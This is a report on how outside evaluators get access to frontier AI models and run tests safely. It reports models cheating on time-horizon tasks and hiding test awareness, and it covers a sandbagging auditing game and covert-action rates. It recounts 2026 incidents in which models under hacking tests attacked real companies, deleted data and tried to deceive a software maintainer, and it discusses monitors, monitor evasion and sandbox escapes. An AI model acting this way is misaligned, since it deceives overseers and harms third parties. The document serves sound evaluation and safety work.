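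Finally, the contract should give evaluators a way to report an urgent danger. An evaluator who finds one should be able to reach a named person at the developer at any hour, and a senior executive within a day. If the developer doesn't act within a few days, the evaluator should be able to inform a government institute in confidence. OpenAI's published excerpts allow disclosures that the law requires, but the law may not require anyone to report a dangerous model. American trade-secret law protects people who report suspected violations of the law to officials in confidence, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. The contract should explicitly allow a confidential warning in that case too.

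## Giving access without handing over the weights

After signing a contract, the developer has to give the evaluator access to the model. A chat window is enough for some tests. Others involve retraining the model or reading its internal activity, and the developer has to allow this without letting a copy of the weights leave its control.

### Why developers guard the weights

Model weights are expensive to produce but can be copied for very little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) mentions the investment and intellectual property at stake, and the harm that a capable model could do in the wrong hands. A developer that finds a flaw in its model can add a filter or close a user's account, but it can't do either with a stolen copy. A thief could also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss to see how dangerous it could become.

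The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code tells developers that sign it to keep a register of every device storing unreleased weights, to encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and to decrypt them only in temporary memory. It also suggests limiting how much output a connection can return, which makes it harder to smuggle weights out. Evaluators can run into the same limit when a test needs a lot of output.

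Evaluators who work directly with a model's weights tend to be employees of the developer or people with close ties to it. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its test questions secret.

### Black-box access

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. Charnock and colleagues also count several extras as black-box: earlier snapshots of the model, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces, and the ability to switch filters off. An evaluator who has only the public product gets none of these.

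METR (2026) had several kinds of access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It could query the final model and a "railfree" version, and read the raw reasoning traces. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and gave METR a guide to setting up the harness. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure robust, but an evaluator who saw only the scores would not have known there was a problem.

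Reasoning traces can also change how evaluators interpret a good result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly, which suggested that it was not sandbagging. But in 52% of samples, its traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, while none did in the comparison condition. A model that suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so the good scores are weaker evidence than they look.

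The main danger of black-box access comes from the model's outputs. A helpful-only model's answers about weapons are hazardous wherever the evaluator stores them, and a competitor could train its own model on leaked reasoning traces.

Black-box tests also miss things, because nobody can try every prompt. A model might misbehave only when it sees a rare phrase that the evaluator never thinks to type. METR also said that if a later model showed less bad behaviour, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether the developer had fixed the problem or the model had learned to evade monitoring.

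### Grey-box access

Grey-box access also lets evaluators see some of a model's internals and adjust the model in some ways. Token probabilities are one useful addition. A model writes one token at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Interfaces usually report these as logarithms (log-probabilities), which an evaluator can add up to find the probability of a longer answer.

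Suppose a model chooses a harmful answer to a multiple-choice question 2% of the time. An evaluator who asks the question 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing that answer, since 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 attempts. An evaluator who can see the token probabilities can read the 2% from a single query. This works best when the model answers immediately. If the model reasons at length first, the probability of each answer depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so the evaluator still has to repeat the question.

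Token probabilities can also reveal part of a model's design. A model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers, perhaps 8,000 of them, into scores for perhaps 100,000 tokens. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same 8,000 patterns. Someone who collects slightly more than 8,000 complete lists can calculate the number of patterns, which is the model's width. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who recovered this kind of detail. A developer can make the attack harder by returning only the few most likely tokens, but the evaluator can then no longer see rare answers.

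The other major addition is fine-tuning, or training the model further on the evaluator's own examples. The evaluator uploads the examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on its servers, and the evaluator queries that copy. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, which gives a more reliable estimate of the most the model can do. Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning, because a service that rejects harmful examples would block many of the tests. The examples become a security risk, since an attacker could learn from them how to undo the model's safety training.

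Grey-box evaluators may also see how the developer's filters respond to each prompt. This helps them find weak points much faster than they could by guessing from refusals, but a leaked list of those weak points would help attackers just as much.

### White-box access

White-box access lets evaluators examine and change all of a model's internals. These include activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text) and gradients (how much a small change in each number would affect a chosen outcome). Evaluators can also fine-tune the model towards an objective they design and test the filters separately from the model.

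An evaluator can use activations to look for things the model doesn't write down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model expressed awareness of being tested 0.8% of the time, but methods that read its activations detected unexpressed awareness 6.5% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness, a technique called steering, certain kinds of bad behaviour increased somewhat.

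In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited o3's reasoning traces instead. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test of o3 might therefore have understated its tendency to act covertly by about half. Editing traces is simpler than steering, but standard black-box access doesn't allow such edits.

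People who can see a model's activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including its weights. Charnock and colleagues consider this kind of access the greatest security risk of the three they describe, though they think developers can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own servers.

Definitions of these labels differ. Apollo calls access to activations white-box, while Charnock and colleagues classify viewing some activations as grey-box and reserve white-box for full access. A contract for "white-box access" could easily cause a dispute, so listing each function the evaluator can use is safer.

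### Combining access with information

Evaluators also need information about the model they are testing. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge or may be following its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. An evaluator who has read the system prompt can often tell which. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three access levels that combine access to the model with information about it.

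| Level | Model access | Information | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, snapshots, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces, filters on or off | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, brief statements about in-house results, how the filters work and perform | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling controls and filter responses | Adds tool settings and detailed descriptions of in-house test methods | Large jumps in capability |
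| AL3 | Adds full activations and gradients, custom training objectives and direct access to filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full in-house reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds | Step changes in capability, release decisions that depend on the results, or models that secure tools can protect |

AL1 and AL2 both give evaluators at least 20 business days, and AL3 gives them more. Developers can use different levels for different parts of an engagement. A developer worried about revealing its training data, for example, could offer deeper access to the model instead. But information can't fully replace access. Charnock and colleagues note that a hidden trigger may be very hard to find with black-box queries, even if the evaluator has the whole training dataset.

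Charnock and colleagues interpret their access levels as matching the EU Code's standards for best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Under the Code, evaluators should get activations, gradients, reasoning traces and the least protected version of the model "as appropriate", which leaves a developer plenty of room to argue for giving less access.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was within reach for leading developers. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access to a closed model. OpenAI's November agreement with Goodfire may change that. Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training, according to ITPro, but their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones found the description of Goodfire's access vaguer than those for the other three agreements.

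It can be difficult to decide in advance how much access to give. OpenAI normally provides models that are intended for release and gives more access when an evaluation needs it, so the evaluator has to make the case for more. Apollo proposes the opposite default, in which outside evaluators get the same kinds of access the in-house team used unless the developer can show that they don't need them. A manager can apply Apollo's rule quickly because the in-house team already knows which methods it used, but the rule sets a low standard if that team did little testing.

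### An experiment with hidden abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested whether deeper access helps evaluators catch a model that hides its abilities. A red team altered five copies of an open model. It trained two to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, each of the two had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test, which showed that the ability was still there. The other three were honest, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

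A blue team of three or four people then had to work out which models were underperforming. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes (simple detectors trained on the model's activations), but it could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while flipping a coin would have got two or three right on average. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three of the others.

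The probes correctly indicated deception in one model, but the odd habits also triggered them. The team had trouble deciding which signals to trust.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers written by a stronger model. It caught the underperformer it had missed in the first phase, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, because training also improved some of the honest ones. A higher score after training therefore did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

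Training was much better at recovering the hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored full performance in every underperforming model, but training on other tests did not work. For an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is, recovering the ability matters more than knowing whether the model was sandbagging.

Only one blue team took part, and it faced ten models, five of them in a practice round. The underperformers had also learned to fail in a simple way. Taylor and colleagues warn that it might be harder to train this behavior out of a model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own.

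*AuditBench* (2026) found less benefit from seeing a model's internals. It used AI agents to investigate models with hidden behaviours, and gave each agent ten guesses. On one group of models, tools that read activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On another group, the rate stayed at about 34%. The best black-box tools did better than any tool that used activations.

These results favour adding fine-tuning to black-box access first when a test has to establish the limit of a model's abilities. Fine-tuning worked in the sandbagging game, and a developer can provide it without revealing the weights. The case for access to activations is stronger when the evaluator suspects that the model recognises tests, because Anthropic found much more awareness of being tested in Mythos Preview's activations than in its written reasoning.

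### Restricted interfaces

The most common way to protect the weights is an API (application programming interface), a connection through which the evaluator's software can send only certain requests and receive only certain data. A developer can offer fine-tuning, token probabilities or selected activations through an API while keeping the model on its own servers. It can also log each user's activity and issue accounts that expire automatically.

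Someone has to build these functions, and an evaluator can run only the tests that the interface supports. The evaluator also can't see what is behind the connection, as SecureBio found when ChatGPT Agent changed partway through the tests. Rerunning a small fixed set of prompts every morning would reveal some changes, but not all.

An API also lets the developer see the evaluator's questions, which may then end up in training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. The EU Code bars developers from storing or analysing evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. OpenAI offers to retain no data where this is needed, but in both cases the evaluator still has to trust the developer.

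### Work on the developer's premises

Some material is too sensitive or too dependent on internal systems to provide through an API. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between July 21 and August 11, 2026, their two evaluators could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to Channel NewsAsia. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and lent them devices that "never left the premises".

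This protects the weights well, but it takes a lot of staff time. Those dates cover 16 working days. If one OpenAI employee had spent seven hours a day with the visitors, the total would have been 112 hours, almost as much as one member of the hypothetical in-house team can give to testing in a four-week window. The two evaluators found serious vulnerabilities, so the time was probably well spent. On-site work is harder to justify for a standard question set that would run just as well over an API.

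Developers also worry that outside evaluators will take secrets to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would worsen the shortage of evaluators. If a firm with six specialists sent one to a developer for four months, that person would be unavailable to every other developer for several release cycles.

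Such long engagements have already begun. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo is putting six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to training checkpoints, records of training changes and behaviour that the monitoring systems flagged. Working on site doesn't guarantee access, however. METR has said outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI described METR's assessment as narrower than METR's proposal, and that Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

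### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that even the computer's owner can't read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a signing key. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory and signs a fingerprint of the software running inside. Other people can check that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software they have inspected.

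A developer and an evaluator can use an enclave to test a model without either seeing the other's secrets. Trask and colleagues describe the process:

1. One side rents the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side checks the signed fingerprint of the enclave's software.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads its questions and scoring code.
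4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide secret portions, provided the software confirms that those portions use only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and gives the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

In a 2026 trial, Google ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, in an enclave on its cloud service. The test questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. No model had ever processed them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own questions on harmful content in the local context. Trask and colleagues describe only one earlier trial of this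 kind of system with a language model, a 2024 pilot with the UK institute and Anthropic that ran GPT-2, an old model, on five rows of a biology dataset.

The 2026 trial was an advance, but it did not implement the full design. Google did not rewrite the model's software to use only open-source parts, so AVERI could not inspect or restrict all the code. Nobody outside Google could fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint. Google also signed and verified the report that was supposed to prove which software was running.

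The last point is the most serious. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them. In this trial Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the verification service, so AVERI had to place much of its trust in the company it was protecting its questions from. A trial on another company's cloud would be more convincing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that enclaves are not secure by design against someone with physical access to the hardware, so users must also trust the cloud provider to guard its buildings.

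The trial was also small. It used a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the largest models have more than a trillion parameters and need many chips. Computing overhead is less of a concern, as Trask and colleagues put it at under 5%. They say most of the difficulty now lies in legal agreements and code review, which makes an enclave a poor choice for an evaluator who wants to change the test every hour. The trial also involved only questions and answers, so it showed a way to keep a test secret but did not try white-box methods.

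### Having the developer's staff run the tests

An evaluator can also write a test and ask the developer's staff to run it. This suits tests that need a lot of computing power or access to model internals that no interface exposes. The weights stay with the developer, which doesn't need to build a new access system. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss was similar, except that OpenAI's staff also designed the experiment and outsiders reviewed it.

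The drawback is that the evaluator depends on the developer's staff at every step. If staff take a day to return each result, an evaluator with ten days gets at most ten attempts, and a typing error can use up one of them. Debugging the code first on a model with public weights helps. The evaluator also has to trust that staff ran the right code on the right version and returned everything. Full logs and a few questions with known answers would catch honest mistakes, but probably not a determined attempt to mislead.

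Staff who run the code will also see the test. An evaluator that plans to reuse secret questions should use them only in an enclave, and give staff only tests that it is willing to reveal.

### Time and usage limits

An evaluator with excellent access for three days may learn less than one with ordinary access for a month. The EU Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and test methods, not as a fixed minimum. It adds that evaluators need enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

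Developers have often given evaluators much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, half the Code's period. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build their own harness or repeat failed tests, and tend to find only obvious weaknesses.

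Evaluators may also be unable to use all the time they get, because many share a usage-limited connection. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. He attributed the short access windows and limited connections to this dependence, which presumably also makes evaluators reluctant to complain.

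A usage cap can lower a model's score as well as slow the work. OpenAI cites hacking tests by the UK institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. Suppose five testers equally share a connection that handles a million tokens a minute, and one wants to run ten tasks ten times each. Running day and night, that tester would need about three and a half days for the 100 attempts at the smaller budget and 35 days at the larger one. An evaluator with only a week would have to choose the smaller budget and would risk underestimating the model.

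Usage limits also determine how rare a failure the evaluator can rule out. Suppose an evaluator can send 2,000 requests a day, and one run of a test takes 50 requests. That allows 40 runs a day. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result (the 95% upper bound). For small rates it is approximately:

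upper bound ≈ 3/n

| Days of testing | Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 400 | 0.75% |
| 20 | 800 | 0.375% |

If four testers shared the 2,000 requests equally, each would have only 50 runs after five days, and the bound would be about 6%. An evaluator with the whole connection would need 3,000 runs, or 75 days, to lower the bound to 0.1%. Even the 20-day result would be weak reassurance for a popular product. If users carried out a million similar tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.375% would mean 3,750 failures. The formula applies only if there are no failures. A single failure in the first 200 runs would raise the bound from 1.5% to about 2.4%.

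The calculation is valid only if the runs are independent and representative of real use. If the 200 runs are 20 tasks repeated ten times each, and each task nearly always turns out the same way, the evaluator has learned about as much as it would from 20 runs, and the bound would be about 14%. If the model behaves better because it recognises the test, as o3 apparently did, more runs won't fix the problem. The evaluator would need more realistic tasks, or access that lets it change what the model believes about its situation.

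Twenty business days would fill the invented developer's whole release window. The developer could give the evaluator an earlier snapshot of the model to set up the harness, find errors in the tasks and decide which tests matter most. The evaluator can then use its time with the final model for those tests alone, with a reserved share of the connection. Runs on the snapshot should not count towards the 3/n bound unless the evaluator has good reason to think the final model behaves in the same way.

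## Running tests safely in an outside environment

To test a model's hacking skills, an evaluator tells it to break into computers, often with its misuse filters switched off, and leaves it to work for hours. If the model can reach real systems from the test environment, it may break into them. In 2026 this happened at Irregular, which tests models for several developers, and models also acted against real people during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The developers had supplied models with reduced safeguards and the evaluators had supplied the environments, but neither had made sure the combination was safe.

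### The open connection at Irregular

In Irregular's tests, a model had to find a hidden piece of data, called the flag, on a simulated network. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Irregular built and ran the environment, and a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the connection. Nobody had tested whether the prompt's claim about internet access was true.

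Anthropic began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs:

- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
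- Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic published its report while it was still trying to reach the third.

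The search had missed some transcripts. While collecting material for METR in August, Anthropic found another group of runs with internet access, including a fourth incident in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems. This happened in January, three months before the earliest incident in the first report. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents, now covering seven runs, and nothing else as serious. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the company had not mentioned in July.

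Ordinary spot checks would probably have missed all six bad runs. If staff had read 1,000 of the original 141,006 transcripts at random, they would have had about a 4% chance of picking any of the six, and they would have needed to read about 15,400 for an even chance. Reading only the start of each transcript would not have helped much either, because the incidents usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

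The same environment caused problems for Irregular's other clients. OpenAI reported that one of its models broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target, and used login details it had found to operate the site. A Meta model exploited a weakness in another company's online service. According to Hamit (2026), Meta learned of this from Irregular and promised a full retrospective.

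The companies differ in how much blame they accept. Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic said it and Irregular could both have checked every route to the internet before the tests, monitored them live, and read more of the transcripts and network logs. It also said it was treating the fixes as its own responsibility. Irregular says it plans to document each test's set-up more clearly with its clients.

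Irregular's explanation of the matching name is less satisfactory. The company says it normally checks fictional names against real ones, that this domain was not widely known, and that human oversight was to blame. It also says it needs to repeat the checks because new domains appear constantly. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward pointed out that these explanations imply different causes. Repeating the check would help only if the real domain had become relevant after Irregular built the test. He also criticised Irregular for giving no dates and not naming the people responsible for the fixes. A client would need that information to decide whether to use the environment again.

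### The deliberate connection at AISI

Between July 25 and 28, models that AISI was testing took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs of a hacking exercise, which AISI ran with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

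In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of July 28. Within about an hour, staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. Later that day AISI disabled access to the models for all users and briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, so it was the institute's general security monitoring that caught the problem.

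AISI identifies several weaknesses in its set-up. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider that decision soon enough as models improved. The prompt named the networks that the models could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not specify what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to believe that the task had no permitted solution.

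The runs also affected one another. One agent left messages and accounts in public that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had exposed. This makes the runs more dangerous and their results harder to interpret, because some of the 122 attempts had help from other agents and were not independent.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that confusing the summer's incidents with one another would lead to the wrong fixes. A connection test would have revealed Irregular's mistake, but AISI would have learned nothing new from one.

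### How the warnings spread

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its transcripts and finds three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| July 28 | AISI detects its own incident and stops the tests |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| August 3 | AISI notifies OpenAI |
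| August 4 | AISI and OpenAI publish their accounts |
| August 5 | Meta discloses its incident |
| September 9 | Anthropic publishes its fuller analysis, including the January incident |

Irregular ran the environment but learned about the problem from a client, Anthropic, which took three days, including a weekend, to report it. Any other client's models being tested there during that time may still have had internet access. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI, though it may have needed some of that time to work out which models were involved. A 24-hour deadline for the first notice would have made both warnings faster.

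People whose systems a model has attacked may not know where to complain, or even that an AI model was involved. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends setting up a channel for reports from outsiders. Before publishing anything, AISI contacted the software platform GitHub, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left there and notify affected users.

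The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An open connection that no model used would probably qualify. Evaluators have a commercial reason to stay quiet about such mistakes, so a contract should require them to report near-misses too. A near-miss report in January might have prevented what followed at Irregular.

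### What Anthropic now asks of its partners

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company had spent months strengthening its own security but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Before restarting the tests, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows.

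By default, a hacking test should run in a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) without internet access, connected only to the model's own API. The evaluator should store the access keys outside the sandbox and has to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

The evaluator can run a simple check by trying to reach several outside addresses from inside the sandbox and confirming that every attempt fails. The evaluator should repeat this from each machine that the model might take over during the exercise, since at Irregular these machines also had internet access. Done properly, the check would have caught the fault behind all four of Anthropic's incidents and behind OpenAI's and Meta's. Checking only when the environment is built isn't enough, because someone may change a setting later.

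Anthropic asks partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the evaluation begins. The model first analyses the configuration without running anything, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the exercise runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

This would probably have revealed the open connection at Irregular, but a much simpler test would have too. It is more useful against failures like OpenAI's, in which models escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. The second sandbox is important because without it, a successful escape would cause the incident the test is meant to prevent. The American agencies advise using AI systems for such tests only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

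Anthropic recommends testing containment at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to return results, which leaves little time for this. An evaluator could do most of the testing between releases with an earlier model, then repeat a shorter version with the new one.

**Confirming that the task can be solved.** If a target is offline or a task is impossible, a model often looks for another way to finish. Two of the models at Irregular turned to real systems after they had trouble reaching their simulated targets, and AISI's faulty prompt made some runs look impossible. The evaluator can guard against this by having a person or a script complete the task in its final configuration and keeping a record of the solution.

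Making tasks solvable reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. AISI found that in some runs, models went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Models should also have a way to give up. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's published practices don't mention a way to give up, but one would be easy to add.

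**Prompts should state limits as instructions.** Every prompt should list the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Anthropic advises writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas a model that has been told it has no access may mistake the real internet for part of the simulation.

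Both tests lacked some clear limits on what the models could do. Irregular says its instructions included the internal addresses where the model should find its target, while Anthropic says none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Both statements may be correct, because telling a model where to find its target doesn't forbid it from attacking anything else. AISI's models had a list of forbidden systems but no rules for using the internet.

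It is less clear how far instructions would have changed the models' behaviour. Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, and the model went ahead much less often. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

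Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found something similar when they recreated the AISI test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results, though less markedly. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the AISI transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

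These results changed Anthropic's explanation of the Irregular incidents. In July the company had described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude's reasoning described the targets as simulated. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and pursued the task recklessly. Evaluators should still write clear limits, since they help with some models and take almost no effort to write, but should design the environment as though the model will ignore those limits. AISI (2026) reached the same conclusion in October, writing that environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

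Anthropic's last practice is to continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. The monitor, which may be another model or a set of rules, needs to be given the scope of the exercise. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

In both environments, a monitor that stopped a run at its first contact with an outside system would have left the model much less time to do damage. AISI discovered the activity on July 28, up to three days after it began, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

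Irregular argues that such monitoring is difficult. In a hacking test, the evaluator asks the model to carry out an attack, so ordinary security tools raise alarms constantly. This is a problem for monitoring that has to identify suspicious actions, but much less of a problem for monitoring that checks where traffic is going. In a sealed environment, any contact with an outside address other than the model's API is a violation, however innocent it looks.

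Anthropic's tests also support watching the network. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Other monitors, which reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning. The live monitors may be somewhat less reliable than these results suggest, since Anthropic built them after it knew what had happened.

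### Changes since the incidents

Anthropic has resumed outside hacking tests under the new practices. For its own tests, it built a classifier that can block an attempted escape before the action runs, end the task and alert a person. It also searched recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigurations that models had used, so such mistakes were evidently not limited to Irregular. None of them had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

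AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests for about two months. By October 1 it had tightened its internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could then resume most of its testing. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. AISI also said it would check that tasks are solvable and audit past evaluations for similar behaviour.

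Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs and added safeguards to the environment. It is expanding manual review and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also promised an open white paper on running such tests safely, including standards for internet access, but gave no date and does not appear to have published it by early December. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before offering its services.

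OpenAI said in August that it would review how it identifies high-risk evaluations and how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, access keys, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test and incident reporting. These are the right subjects, but the announcement contains no specific requirements for evaluators.

METR is due to investigate both sets of incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it will extend this if METR needs longer. In August, AISI was still settling the scope of its own review with METR. METR does not appear to have published either investigation. METR (2026) also reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no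 evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update.

A developer that relies on one evaluator for its hacking tests could go without them for a month or two because of another client's incident, so it should keep a small test suite that its own staff can run.

### Who should do each check

At Irregular, each company apparently assumed something about the other's work. The simplest way to prevent such assumptions is to assign each check to the side that controls what is being checked, and to require that side to show the other its evidence. The division of checks below draws on Anthropic's practices, the American agencies' guidance and the mistakes made in 2026.

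| Check | Responsible | What the other side does |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to allow reduced safeguards or internet access | Developer | Evaluator explains in writing what the test would lose without them |
| Confirm that no machine can reach the internet | Evaluator, before every evaluation | Developer sees the results before switching on access to the model |
| Test whether the model can escape | Evaluator, under close supervision | Developer supplies the model and reviews any weaknesses |
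| Confirm that the task is solvable and the model can give up | Evaluator | Developer sees a record of a successful solution |
| Compare fictional names with real companies and websites | Evaluator, before every evaluation | Developer sees the date of the last check |
| Write the targets, permitted actions and limits | Evaluator | Developer compares the full prompt, including its own instructions, with the network plan |
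| Prevent one run from affecting the next | Evaluator, using fresh machines each time | Developer looks for shared accounts or messages in the transcripts |
| Issue access keys and cancel them if necessary | Developer | Evaluator stores them outside the sandbox |
| Monitor the run and stop it | Evaluator | Developer receives alerts and can cut off the model |
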